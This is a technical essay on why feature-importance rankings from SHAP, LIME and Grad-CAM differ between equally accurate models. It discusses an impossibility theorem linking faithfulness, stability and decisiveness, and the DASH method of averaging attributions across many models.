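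The construction starts with any classifier and any unrelated smooth, bounded function. It adds a constant to make the function positive wherever the classifier outputs "yes", and subtracts a constant to make it negative wherever the classifier outputs "no". Neither constant changes the function's gradient. Close to the boundary between the two outputs, the construction scales the shifted function down to zero so that it has no jump.

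For example, suppose a model's score is x1, so it answers "yes" whenever x1 is positive. A second model's score is sin(x2) + 2 when x1 is positive and sin(x2) − 2 when x1 is negative, except in a narrow strip around x1 = 0. It gives every input the same label as the first model. But outside the strip, its gradient with respect to x1 is zero, so a gradient-based explanation ranks x2 first for nearly every input.

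The theorem requires the two models to agree on labels but not on scores. SHAP values computed for the label would be identical for both models, given the same background sample. Training also constrains the scores, because the usual loss functions penalise a probability that is too high or too low even when the predicted label is right. The theorem therefore proves that accuracy alone does not determine the gradients, but it does not establish how much they vary in trained networks.

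To measure how much retraining reorders features, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of several data sets. In one set of runs they changed only the initial weights, and in another they removed a single training case. They ranked features by plain gradients and counted how many top-five features two networks had in common for the same test case. As a baseline, they compared different test cases in the same network.

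| Data | Same case, new initial weights | Same case, one training case removed | Different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Adult income | 83% | 89% | 46% |
| Epileptic seizures | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin dose | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |

The seizure networks were about 97.5 per cent accurate, and for 94 per cent of test cases all 24 networks in a comparison gave the same label. Yet two networks' explanations of the same recording typically shared fewer than one of their top five features, no more than one network's explanations of two unrelated recordings did. The features are 178 successive readings of brain activity, and neighbouring readings are probably correlated, so collinearity may explain part of this result. For 57 per cent of German Credit applicants, at least two networks also disagreed about the label.

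The same experiment suggests that a shared starting point makes explanations more alike. Networks that classified images of colon tissue started from ImageNet weights, and their gradient maps had an average structural similarity of 0.82 between seeds. The average was only 0.25 for networks that classified pictures of clothing and did not start from ImageNet weights. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the starting point may not account for the whole gap.

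### Swapping two interchangeable features

Caraker and colleagues also give an argument that applies to every type of model, including forests and neural networks. Two features, x1 and x2, are interchangeable if swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged. For any model that ranks x1 above x2, there is a second model that uses x2 wherever the first uses x1, and vice versa. Both models have the same error over the whole population, but the attributions of x1 and x2 are swapped. For example, the swap turns 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 into 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2.

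This shows that opposite rankings exist among equally good models. Caraker and colleagues go further and conclude that training produces each order half the time. This holds if the training program treats both columns alike, so that x1 comes first as often as x2, and if ties never happen. Two models then have opposite orders 50 per cent of the time.

The assumption about ties is doubtful. Caraker and colleagues admit that their argument for it is informal, and ties do occur when a lasso or a small set of trees uses neither feature. A larger problem is that the 50 per cent applies to runs in which both the data and the seed are new. Interchangeable features have the same relation to the outcome in the population, but in any sample of 1,000 loans, one will predict the outcome slightly better. The swapped model then has a higher training error than the original, and training may favour the same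 feature for every seed. The extreme case is XGBoost without random sampling, whose ranking never changed with the seed.

How far the rate falls depends on how much of the variation comes from the data. Suppose that the gap between the two attributions is normally distributed with an average of zero, and that a share r of its variance comes from the data. Averaged over data sets, two models trained on the same data then disagree with probability

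arccos(r)/π.

The chance that a new seed alone reverses the order of two interchangeable features is 50 per cent if the data contribute none of the variance in the gap between their importances, 33 per cent if they contribute half, and zero if they contribute all of it. Caraker and colleagues estimated the shares by combining seven simulated data sets with seven model seeds at ρ = 0.9. For the best of 30 boosted models, the data accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in importance, the model seed for 41 per cent, and interaction and noise for the rest. If the gap between interchangeable features varies in the same proportions, a new seed alone reverses a little under 40 per cent of such pairs.

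Some pairs do reach 50 per cent on fixed data, as the breast-cancer models showed. This result describes those features in that sample, and symmetry alone would not have predicted it.

### When one feature matters more

Few real features are exactly interchangeable. If one has a larger effect on the outcome, the swapped model predicts worse, and a large enough difference stops the reversals. Caraker and colleagues simulated this with pairs of features whose effects differed by a set amount. A difference of 0.2 means effects of 1.1 and 0.9. The table gives the flip rates:

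| Correlation | Equal effects | Difference 0.2 | Difference 0.5 | Difference 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The difference needed grows with the correlation. But a second set of runs in the same paper, with 20 XGBoost models at a correlation of 0.9, had no flips for differences of 0.2 or more, where the table shows flip rates of 48 and 40 per cent. Caraker and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of runs support the general pattern, but neither gives a reliable threshold.

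The limit on precision from the linear example explains the pattern. With 1,000 cases and noise of variance 1, a true difference of 0.2 between two features' effects is 3.2 standard deviations of the best possible estimate at ρ = 0.5, one standard deviation at 0.95 and 0.45 at 0.99. Two least-squares models fitted to separate samples would rank the features differently less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.5, 27 per cent at 0.95 and 44 per cent at 0.99. With 100,000 cases, the rankings would almost never differ, even at 0.99. More data therefore makes the order stable for features with different effects, but not for features with equal ones.

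In the clearest case, only one of the two features affects the outcome. Caraker and colleagues simulated such a pair with a correlation of 0.9 and trained boosted models on 50 new data sets. The features never changed places in the ranking, although the one with no effect still received about 7 per cent of the attribution in the best of 30 models. They also found that in simulated credit data, income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, kept the same order in all 25 models, while credit score and years of employment, with a correlation of 0.92, had a flip rate of 12 per cent.

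## Decisiveness, and why the three requirements conflict

A full ranking is decisive if it puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair. Many explanations settle less than that, and each form has its own version of decisiveness. With ten features there are 45 pairs:

| Explanation | Decisive if it | Comparisons it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of each attribution | calls every feature positive or negative | 10, each with zero |
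| Top feature | names exactly one feature | 9 of 45 pairs |
| Unordered top-three list | names exactly three features | 21 of 45 pairs |
| Full order | puts one feature first in every pair | 45 of 45 pairs |

The shorter forms stay the same after retraining more often, because two models whose rankings differ only in ninth and tenth place still give the same top three. But retraining can change the top of the list too. In their project's code repository, Caraker and colleagues report that 50 models retrained on the breast-cancer data produced 24 different top-three rankings. For 45 per cent of applicants in the German Credit data, equally good models gave different top features.

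### How decisive each method is

Two features tie under exact SHAP only when their values are equal, as in model C, where x1 and x2 get one point each at x1 = x2 = 1. More commonly, features tie because the model never uses them, so they all get zero. If a boosted model with 100 features never splits on 40 of them, 780 of the 4,950 feature pairs tie at zero.

LIME usually reports only K features. A reader can reasonably rank the omitted features below the reported ones, but cannot rank them against one another. With 30 features and K = 10, LIME omits 20 features, which leaves 190 of the 435 pairs of features unordered.

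Grad-CAM sets every negative total to zero, so those locations tie. In the earlier example with channel weights of 4 and −1, three of the four cells end at zero. Two are empty, and the third contains the tail, which lowered the score for "dog".

A program that sorts the features has to print them in some order, so it may break ties by column number. The list then looks decisive, but the order of the tied features contains no information about the model. The ranking is still faithful to the scores, because faithfulness only restricts pairs with different attributions. A ranking of a single model's features can therefore always be both faithful and decisive, and the requirements can conflict only when there is a second model.

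### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues published their theorem in May 2026. Let φ(j, f) be the attribution of feature j in model f, and write j ≻ k if the ranking puts j above k. A ranking never puts two features above each other. The three requirements are:

- Faithful to f: j ≻ k whenever φ(j, f) > φ(k, f).
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Decisive: for every two features, j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

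The theorem also needs the Rashomon property, which holds if two admissible models f and f′ order some pair in opposite ways:

φ(j, f) > φ(k, f) and φ(k, f′) > φ(j, f′).

In the paper's version, this holds for every pair within a group of correlated features, but the proof uses only one pair. If the property holds, no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable and decisive. The proof has four steps:

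1. Take a pair of features that two admissible models order in opposite ways.
2. Because the ranking is decisive, it puts one of the two first. Call that feature j and the other k.
3. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for the model in which k has the larger attribution.
4. Faithfulness to that model requires k above j, which is a contradiction.

For models A and B, the marginal SHAP values at x1 = x2 = 1 are (2, 0) and (0, 2), respectively. A ranking faithful to A therefore puts x1 first, while one faithful to B puts x2 first. Because the ranking must be the same for both models, putting either feature first makes it unfaithful to one of them.

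The proof applies equally to LIME coefficients, the cells of a Grad-CAM map, and local or global scores, because it doesn't depend on how the attributions are computed. It also doesn't use correlation or accuracy, which matter only because they determine which models are admissible and whether those models disagree.

### What each pair of requirements permits

Suppose that models A and B each have an extra term 3·x3, where x3 is independent of the other two features. At x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, the attributions are (2, 0, 3) for A and (0, 2, 3) for B. Giving up one requirement at a time leads to these rankings:

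| Requirements kept | Ranking for A | Ranking for B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and decisive | x3, x1, x2 | x3, x2, x1 | The order changes on retraining |
| Stable and decisive | x3, x1, x2 | x3, x1, x2 | The order is wrong for B |
| Faithful and stable | x3, then x1 and x2 unranked | x3, then x1 and x2 unranked | One pair stays open |

The last row requires a looser definition of faithfulness than the theorem's. Under that definition, a ranking faithful to A must put x1 above x2, so leaving them unranked is unfaithful. Faithfulness and stability then conflict even without decisiveness, because A requires x1 above x2, B requires x2 above x1, and no ranking can do both.

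Decisiveness becomes necessary if "faithful" means only that the ranking never reverses a model's order. An unranked pair then doesn't make the ranking unfaithful, and the four-step proof still works. Caraker and colleagues use this looser sense when they measure unfaithfulness, counting only the pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order. Their summary of the theorem, "pick two", is correct in this sense, but in the strict sense the choice is between faithfulness and stability.

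Even in the looser sense, a stable ranking may order very few pairs, because a single admissible model that reverses a pair's order removes that comparison. In the example, x3 stays first because its weight of 3 exceeds any weight x1 or x2 can take within the earlier margin of 0.05 at a correlation of 0.99. If x3 had a weight of 1.5, it would rank below x1 in A and below x2 in B, but above both in C. No pair would then have a settled order.

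### The claim that only two families exist

Caraker and colleagues go on to describe what any method can achieve when features are correlated and the Rashomon property holds. They describe each method by three quantities. Its stability S is the average rank correlation between two independent runs. Its unfaithfulness U is the probability that it puts two interchangeable features in the opposite order to a randomly chosen model. The last quantity is whether it decides every pair. They conclude that there are exactly two families:

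| Family | Stability S | Unfaithfulness U | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings from a single model | At most 1 − 3m²/(P³ − P) | ½ | Yes |
| Rankings averaged over M models | Approaches 1 as M grows | 0 | No, interchangeable features tie |

Here P is the number of features and m is the number of features in each correlated group. A ranking computed from one model is faithful to that model, so the ½ applies only to other models.

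The limit on S is very weak. With 30 features in correlated pairs, it is 0.9996, which is the correlation between two rankings that differ only by swapping two adjacent features. A single-model ranking could have an S close to this limit and still reverse the two features a reader cares about, so the flip rate of individual pairs is more informative than S.

The claim covers only methods that turn attributions into one definite ranking, not those that report probabilities, confidence intervals or sets of possible rankings. For example, "worst perimeter ranks above worst area in 52 per cent of retrained models" describes the training procedure and can be both accurate and stable, but readers can't tell from it which feature matters more in the next model.

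Caraker and colleagues tested a method that ranks two features only if the confidence intervals of their attributions do not overlap. They place it in the single-model family, although by their own definition that family ranks every pair, and this method ranked about 22 of 40 correlated pairs. The flip rate for the pairs it ranked was 0.2 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.1 per cent at 0.9, compared with 16.0 and 18.7 per cent for single models that ranked all 40.

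One kind of definite ranking also fits neither family. Suppose a lender averages the attributions of very many models and orders any tied features alphabetically. The resulting ranking is stable and decisive, but it contradicts half of the models on each tied pair. The proof excludes such rankings as suboptimal because a tie would contradict none of the models. But a biologist who can afford to test only one of two tied genes has to choose anyway, so an arbitrary rule does her no harm. The theorem therefore covers only the methods that are best for people who can accept ties.

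Averaging also does not produce exact ties by itself, so someone still has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. The theorem assumes a balanced set of models, in which each interchangeable feature leads equally often. With 25 real models, one average is nearly always slightly higher than the other. In the same simulation, averages over 25 models ordered all 40 pairs, with flip rates between 3 and 4 per cent.

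### Yes-or-no explanations

A ranking can leave two features tied, but some questions allow only "yes" or "no", such as whether a feature raises the prediction or is among the selected features. For these questions, Caraker and colleagues state a stronger result, which they call the bilemma, that faithfulness and stability cannot both hold even without a separate requirement of decisiveness.

If a question has opposite correct answers for two admissible models, any fixed answer is wrong for one of them. Model C (x1 + x2) and the model 2.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 are both in the Rashomon set from the earlier example. At x1 = x2 = 1, the marginal SHAP value of x2 is 1 in model C and −0.5 in the other model. The answer to "Does x2 raise this prediction?" is therefore "yes" for model C and "no" for the other.

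If faithfulness means not contradicting a model, adding a third answer, such as "it depends on the model", removes the conflict. Caraker and colleagues propose a similar remedy, reporting a whole class of equivalent explanations. But the third answer gives up decisiveness because it leaves the question open. The bilemma omits decisiveness as a separate requirement only because its yes-or-no format already requires a definite answer. Any comparison can be put as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is x1 more important than x2?", which has no neutral answer either.

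Such conflicts occur in practice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the contradictory explanations Brunet and colleagues found included attributions of opposite sign for the same feature, and that no diagnostic predicts when this will happen. Averaging absolute SHAP values cannot settle these cases because it discards the signs.

### What a computer has checked

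Caraker and colleagues wrote many of their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In their May 2026 paper, they count 305 theorems and lemmas, derived from 16 assumptions. The impossibility theorem uses none of these assumptions, and its only premise is the Rashomon property.

The results about particular algorithms need more assumptions. For boosted trees, Lean confirms that the ratio of attributions follows from the assumed formula for split counts, but not that real trees split that way. The repository lists 357 theorems and only six assumptions, partly because Caraker and colleagues turned several assumptions into definitions. The split formula is now part of the proofs' definition of a model, which shortens the list of assumptions but doesn't make the formula any more accurate for XGBoost.

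Formal checking found real mistakes. An early version assumed that in every list of models, each feature in a correlated group is the leading feature equally often. A list that repeats one model many times violates this, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any statement could have been proved from them. The current version assumes this balance only for theorems that need it.

The paper is inconsistent about whether its claim that ties are the best response to symmetric features has been checked in Lean. One section includes the claim among the results checked in Lean, while the list of open problems describes it as proved but not in Lean.

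At least one statement outside the list of checked results is wrong. The average rank correlation between a fixed ranking of m features and a random one is 0 for any m ≥ 2, not −1/(m − 1) as the paper states. With two features, for example, the paper's formula gives −1, but a random order matches the fixed one half the time and reverses it half the time, so the average is 0. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on this statement.

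### Is the theorem nearly a tautology?

The Rashomon property means that two models rank a pair of features differently, and the theorem is that no fixed ranking agrees with both. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that "this is just the definition of the Rashomon property". They say they kept the proof simple on purpose, and that their contribution is identifying the property that causes the conflict and working out what methods can still achieve.

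They compare their theorem with one that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow showed that with three or more candidates, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as that no single voter always decides the outcome. The comparison makes the newer theorem look more impressive than it is, as the same appendix acknowledges. In Arrow's theorem, the conditions conflict even though the collective ranking can be based on every ballot. A stable attribution ranking has to be the same whichever model it explains, so the requirements conflict as soon as the order of feature importance differs between two models.

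*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves a less obvious result, that two requirements can conflict even for small changes to the input of a single fixed model. The first is that an attribution must point a rejected applicant towards a change that would get her accepted, whenever such a change is within her reach. The second is that the attribution must vary continuously with the input.

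Suppose a one-feature model rejects everyone between −1 and 1 and accepts everyone else, and applicants can change their value by at most 1.5. At −0.8 only a decrease leads to acceptance, and at 0.8 only an increase does. A continuous attribution that is negative at −0.8 and positive at 0.8 must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point could still get accepted, but she can't learn from a zero attribution which way to change her value.

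Requiring continuity is far weaker than requiring an identical ranking for every model, so the definitions alone don't produce the conflict. Allowing a neutral value of zero doesn't resolve the conflict, because zero is exactly where the explanation fails.

The logic of the Attribution Impossibility is almost a tautology, but experiments must determine whether, and how often, equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Where they do, the theorem shows that no way of sorting the scores can meet all three requirements.

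Changing the scores themselves can still avoid the conflict, because the Rashomon property depends on the attribution method. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a method that assigns every feature the same score, 1/P, in every model. A less trivial method scores each feature by its correlation with the outcome in a fixed data set. All models then get the same ranking, which is faithful to those scores, stable and normally decisive. But x1 and x2 would be ranked in the same order for models A and B, so the user couldn't learn from the ranking which feature a model uses.

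The theorem also applies equally whether a fixed order of two features contradicts one model in a million or half of them. In practice the difference matters. The better fixed order of mean area and mean concave points contradicts only 2 per cent of the breast-cancer models, whereas either order of worst perimeter and worst area contradicts about half.

### When only one model is in use

A lender who deploys model A and never replaces it doesn't need a ranking that also fits B. If A rejected an applicant, what B would have done doesn't explain why. Caraker and colleagues accept this, writing that the theorem describes the Rashomon set, not a single deployed model, and that a fixed program with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. They argue that the conflict arises when someone retrains, audits or compares models, all of which are routine in regulated industries.

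That reply is convincing for retraining and comparison, but less so for audits. They consider an auditor who uses SHAP to test whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected attribute, such as a postcode that reveals race. They prove that if the proxy is collinear with a harmless feature of similar importance, such as income, the audit flags the proxy with a probability of about one half.

The randomness enters during training, however. Once the model exists, two auditors who compute exact SHAP values with the same background sample get the same answer. If model A uses the postcode and model B uses income, the auditors are right to flag A and clear B. The seed changes the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute in this case, although Caraker and colleagues write that the conclusion depends on the seed and not on that reliance. An auditor needs several models only to judge the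 training program as a whole.

Stability across models can even be undesirable. Rawal and colleagues point out that differences between the explanations of equally good models can help a developer choose one. An explanation that stayed the same for models A and B would hide that one of them uses the postcode. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead treats the existence of many equally good models as the problem, because even a perfect explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the set. Its remedy is to narrow the set during training.

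### When the Rashomon property fails

Caraker and colleagues list three ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion: uncorrelated features, a deterministic procedure that produces a single model, and a training algorithm designed to favor some features over others.

The requirements can conflict even when two features are uncorrelated. If the features are equally important, they can still swap places from one model to another while nearly tied, and a decisive ranking has to put one first. A pair avoids this conflict when the difference in importance is larger than the amount by which weight can shift across the models.

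A deterministic procedure does guarantee a stable ranking, but only until the data or settings change.

When training has a built-in preference for some models, whether a ranking is stable depends on which models count. A lender could add a small penalty on x2 so that training always produces model A. Every retrained model would then rank x1 first, and a single ranking would be faithful, stable and decisive for all of them. The ranking would still be unstable across the Rashomon set, which includes model B. Model B would predict just as well, but the lender's program would never return it.

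Starting every run from the same trained network may have a similar effect. Caraker and colleagues ranked the internal components of language models by importance. The average agreement between rankings was 0.54 for ten small models trained separately on simple stories and 0.993 for fine-tuned copies of GPT-2.

The disagreement is probably smaller than the figure of 0.54 suggests. Many of these components are attention heads, units that work in parallel within a layer. Unlike income or tumour area, a head has no fixed identity, so the first head in one model may have the same function as the third in another. When Caraker and colleagues gave all heads in a layer their average score, agreement rose to 0.98. Some of that rise is automatic, because heads with equal scores can no longer change places.

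### The extension to conditional SHAP

Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to conditional SHAP if two features have equal causal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which. This holds even though conditional SHAP gives credit to correlated features that a model does not use, which might be expected to make it more stable. The proof uses the earlier swapping argument, since exchanging the two features in a model leaves its error unchanged and also exchanges their conditional attributions.

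When the effects differ, conditional SHAP may give a stable order. The evidence on how large the difference must be comes from the two conflicting sets of simulations mentioned earlier. These are their full results at a correlation of 0.9, as flip rates:

| Difference in effect | First table | Finer sweep, "marginal" | Finer sweep, "interventional" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.9% | 33.7% |
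| 0.2 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Caraker and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.9 based on the first table, but in the finer sweep it falls between 0.1 and 0.2. A flip rate of 48 per cent corresponds to a split of 13 to 7 among 20 models. If that were the true split, 20 independent models would all agree, as they did in the sweep, only about once in 5,500 runs, so random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gap. A different data sample could explain it if all the models in a run shared one simulated data set, because the sample would then affect every model at once.

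A larger problem is that the sweep didn't test conditional SHAP. The "interventional" column comes from the SHAP software's interventional mode, which computes marginal values. Caraker and colleagues warn that the software doesn't exactly implement conditional SHAP, but they still conclude from the sweep that switching to conditional SHAP offers no advantage.

For linear models, simple algebra supports their conclusion anyway. Take the model b1·x1 + b2·x2 with standardised Gaussian features and a correlation of ρ. At x1 = x2 = 1, Rozenfeld's formula for conditional SHAP gives

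φ(1) − φ(2) = (1 − ρ) · (b1 − b2).

The marginal difference is b1 − b2. Conditioning shrinks this gap, but for any ρ below 1 it doesn't change which feature ranks first. The global ranking doesn't change either. Across the population, the average squares of the two conditional attributions differ by (1 − ρ²) · (b1² − b2²), so the feature with the larger absolute coefficient ranks first, as it does with marginal SHAP.

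Therefore, if two linear models of this kind reverse the global order under marginal SHAP, they also reverse it under conditional SHAP, whether or not the true effects are equal. The two versions can disagree about individuals whose values of x1 and x2 differ, such as the person at (1.1, 0.9). A large enough difference in true effects makes the global order equally stable under both versions, because it keeps the fitted coefficients in the same order after each retraining.

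## Averaging over models, and other ways out

If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, an analyst can train many such models and average their attributions. The averaged attributions may not match those of any single model, but they vary less from one analysis to the next. Caraker and colleagues call this method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. Other methods report a range of attributions, leave some pairs of features unranked, or score correlated features together.

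### DASH step by step

The simple version takes four steps:

1. Train M models on the same data with different seeds.
2. Compute each model's SHAP values for the same cases, with the same background sample.
3. Take the mean absolute SHAP value of every feature in each model.
4. Average these figures over the M models and rank the features by the result.

Models A and B have global marginal figures of (1.60, 0) and (0, 1.60). Their average is (0.80, 0.80), so x1 and x2 tie.

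The averages for x1 and x2 tie exactly only if they include equal numbers of A and B. If 25 training runs return A 13 times and B 12 times, the averages are 0.83 for x1 and 0.77 for x2, and the next 25 runs may reverse the order. Averaging more models shrinks the gap, but if training is equally likely to return A or B, two such averages disagree about the order half the time, however many models go into each.

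The method also needs some randomness in training. Caraker and colleagues' sample code changes only the seed and leaves XGBoost's other settings at their defaults. It would therefore train 25 practically identical models, which would pass the stability test in the same code.

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker and colleagues train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10 to 50 per cent of the columns, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. They keep the models that score close to the best on validation data, then select up to 30 of them, each time adding the model whose use of features differs most from those already chosen. They average the signed SHAP values for each case and then take absolute values. Taking absolute values before averaging would also give a tie for A and B, but the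 results can differ when models disagree about a feature's sign.

### How many models it takes

Let Δ be the mean gap between two features' attributions over all the models that training could return, and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If M models are independent, the variances of their gaps add up to M·σ². Dividing the total by M divides its variance by M², so the average gap has a variance of

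M·σ² / M² = σ²/M.

Its standard deviation is σ/√M. If the average gap is roughly normal, it has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). This equals 5 per cent when Δ√M/σ is 1.645, which gives

M = 1.645² · σ²/Δ² = 2.71·σ²/Δ².

| Δ/σ | Single models with the wrong order | Models needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 44 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 121 |
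| 0.05 | 48% | 1,084 |

An error rate of 5 per cent means that two independent averages still disagree 9.5 per cent of the time.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating Δ and σ from five pilot models, but that is too few for close pairs. If the true Δ/σ is 0.15, the estimate from five models could easily fall anywhere between −0.7 and 1.0, so the pilot isn't enough to tell a pair that needs three models from one that needs a thousand.

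Caraker and colleagues put Δ/σ at about 0.15 for worst perimeter and worst area in the breast-cancer data, so the formula requires averaging about 120 models. Averages of ten models disagreed 45 per cent of the time, no less often than single models did. The rate was 30 per cent with 25 models and zero with 50. The zero is almost certainly an artefact, because only 50 models were available and every average of 50 used the same ones. Under the formula, independent averages of 50 models would disagree about 25 per cent of the time. Caraker and colleagues write that the 50 models reveal the true order, with perimeter slightly ahead, but the gap is only 1.06 standard errors from zero and their own test requires 1.96.

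The derivation treats the models as independent, but they all learn from the same data, so averaging over seeds removes variation due to the seeds and leaves most of the variation due to the data. In the simulation that crossed seven data sets with seven model seeds, Caraker and colleagues replaced the best of 30 models with DASH. This cut the variation due to the model seed by 86 per cent and the variation due to the data by 31 per cent. The data then accounted for 74 per cent of the remaining variation. A lender who retrains on new loans every month should therefore expect a smaller benefit than one who changes only the seed.

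### How much averaging helps

Caraker and colleagues compared several methods on simulated groups of correlated features. These are the flip rates for pairs within a group:

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | all |
| Bootstrap SHAP | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% | all |
| DASH, 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | all |
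| Confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | about 55% |

Bootstrap SHAP repeats the SHAP calculation on resampled data without training more models. It reduces explainer noise but can't show what another training run would have learned, so it does no better than a single explanation. The last method does not rank two features against each other if their confidence intervals overlap.

The single-model rates are far below the 50 per cent expected for interchangeable features, probably because the models in each trial shared a data set that happened to favour one feature. If so, DASH finds the order which that data set favours, and a new data set might favour the opposite order.

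The gains on real data varied widely. This table gives the average rank correlation between 50 runs of each method, all on a fixed division of the data, from Caraker and colleagues:

| Data set | Best of 30 models | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On the breast-cancer data, picking the best of 200 models gave 0.339, while DASH gave 0.925. This is the fairest comparison because both methods train 200 models. The gain on California Housing was small enough to be chance (p = 0.063).

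Selecting diverse models contributes less than averaging them. On the superconductor data, averaging the best-scoring models without selecting for diversity reached 0.976, better than DASH. In the linear simulations, averaging over seeds matched DASH at every correlation. DASH was more stable when the outcome depended on squares and interactions of the features. At a correlation of 0.9, its stability was 0.887, compared with 0.857 for averaging over seeds and 0.811 for the best single model.

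Averaging can also blur real differences between features. In the simulation where only one of two correlated features affected the outcome, DASH gave the other feature 8.9 per cent of the attribution at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 6.8 per cent for the best single model. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH's share for that feature rose to 17.3 per cent.

### In what sense the average is optimal

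A weighted average of attributions from M models has the right mean if the weights add up to 1. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when every weight is 1/M. With three models, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a variance of 0.38·σ², while equal weights give about 0.33·σ². Equal weights therefore give the most stable weighted average for any distribution of attributions with finite variance.

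Caraker and colleagues make the much stronger claim that no unbiased method of any kind has a lower variance. Their proof assumes that each model supplies Fisher information of 1/σ² about the mean attribution. This is true if the attributions are normally distributed, but the information can be higher under other distributions. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median attribution across many models has half the variance of the mean.

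For normally distributed attributions, the median needs 57 per cent more models than the mean. That seems to be the usual case for boosted trees, since a test found no clear departure from normality in 412 of the 435 breast-cancer pairs. The assumption is poor for lasso, which may give a feature zero in one model and a large weight in the next. The mean is also vulnerable to faulty models, because one failed training run can shift it by any amount. Dropping the most extreme 5 per cent of values at each end protects against this, at a cost of about 2.6 per cent in efficiency if the attributions are normally distributed. (Caraker and colleagues give 0.8 per cent, which is too low.)

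The claim that DASH is the best possible stable ranking also relies on dividing all methods into two families, but these leave out rankings with an arbitrary tie-break.

### Which model the average explains

Let F be the model whose prediction is the average of the predictions of f1 to fM. Because SHAP is linear, for any one input and background sample

φ(j, F) = (1/M) · [φ(j, f1) + … + φ(j, fM)].

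The average of the signed SHAP values therefore explains F exactly. For A and B, F is model C, and the tie describes it correctly.

The background sample must be the same for all the models. Suppose an analyst explains A against a sample in which x1 averages 0.5 and x2 averages 0, and B against one with these averages swapped. The attributions are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, which average to (0.5, 0.5). C's attributions are (0.5, 1) with the first sample and (1, 0.5) with the second, so the average matches neither.

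The scale of the output also matters. Software often explains a classifier's log-odds, in which case the averaged attributions explain a model that averages log-odds. Its predictions can differ from those of a model that averages probabilities. If two classifiers give log-odds of 0 and 4, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 88 per cent, while averaging the probabilities gives 74 per cent.

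The average of absolute SHAP values can differ from the SHAP value of F. For example, the earlier Rashomon set contains model C and the model 2.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. At x1 = x2 = 1, their SHAP values for x2 are 1 and −0.5. The absolute values average 0.75, which describes how strongly a typical model responds to x2. But the averaged model is 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2, so its SHAP value for x2 is only 0.25. The two DASH papers therefore measure different things whenever signs conflict.

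For LIME, the link holds only without feature selection. If all models receive the same perturbed copies with the same weights, ordinary least squares and ridge regression both compute the coefficients from the models' outputs with a fixed linear formula, so averaging the outputs averages the coefficients. LIME with feature selection has no such formula. Limited to one feature and without binning, it gives (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, which average to (1, 1), but for C it must give either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

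Two networks can be combined by placing them side by side and averaging their scores. The combined network's Grad-CAM map can differ from the average of the two original maps because Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero. In the dog example, the networks with channel weights of (4, −1) and (1, 2) have totals of −1 and 2 at the tail. Their finished maps show 0 and 2 there, which average 1. The combined network's total is 0.5, so its finished map shows 0.5. Averaging the maps before replacing negative totals with zero avoids this difference.

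Caraker and colleagues ran DASH on LIME attributions from 30 boosted models. The software accepted the attributions and the top features looked plausible, but the trial didn't measure whether the ranking became more stable.

### When the deployed model is not the average

A lender normally deploys one model, and attributions averaged over many models may misdescribe it. If the lender deploys model A, changing x2 has no effect on anyone's score, but DASH still assigns x1 and x2 equal importance. An applicant who relied on that result could spend a year improving x2 without raising their score.

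Caraker and colleagues reply that DASH explains what a training procedure tends to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values beside the average, with a warning about unstable pairs. In the paper on boosting, they treat DASH as an audit to run during validation and advise lenders to record both rankings. They largely concede the objection, since the average can supplement the deployed model's attributions but cannot replace them. The comparison is still useful, because if A gives x2 zero while most other models give it a substantial attribution, the lender learns that the zero is an accident of training.

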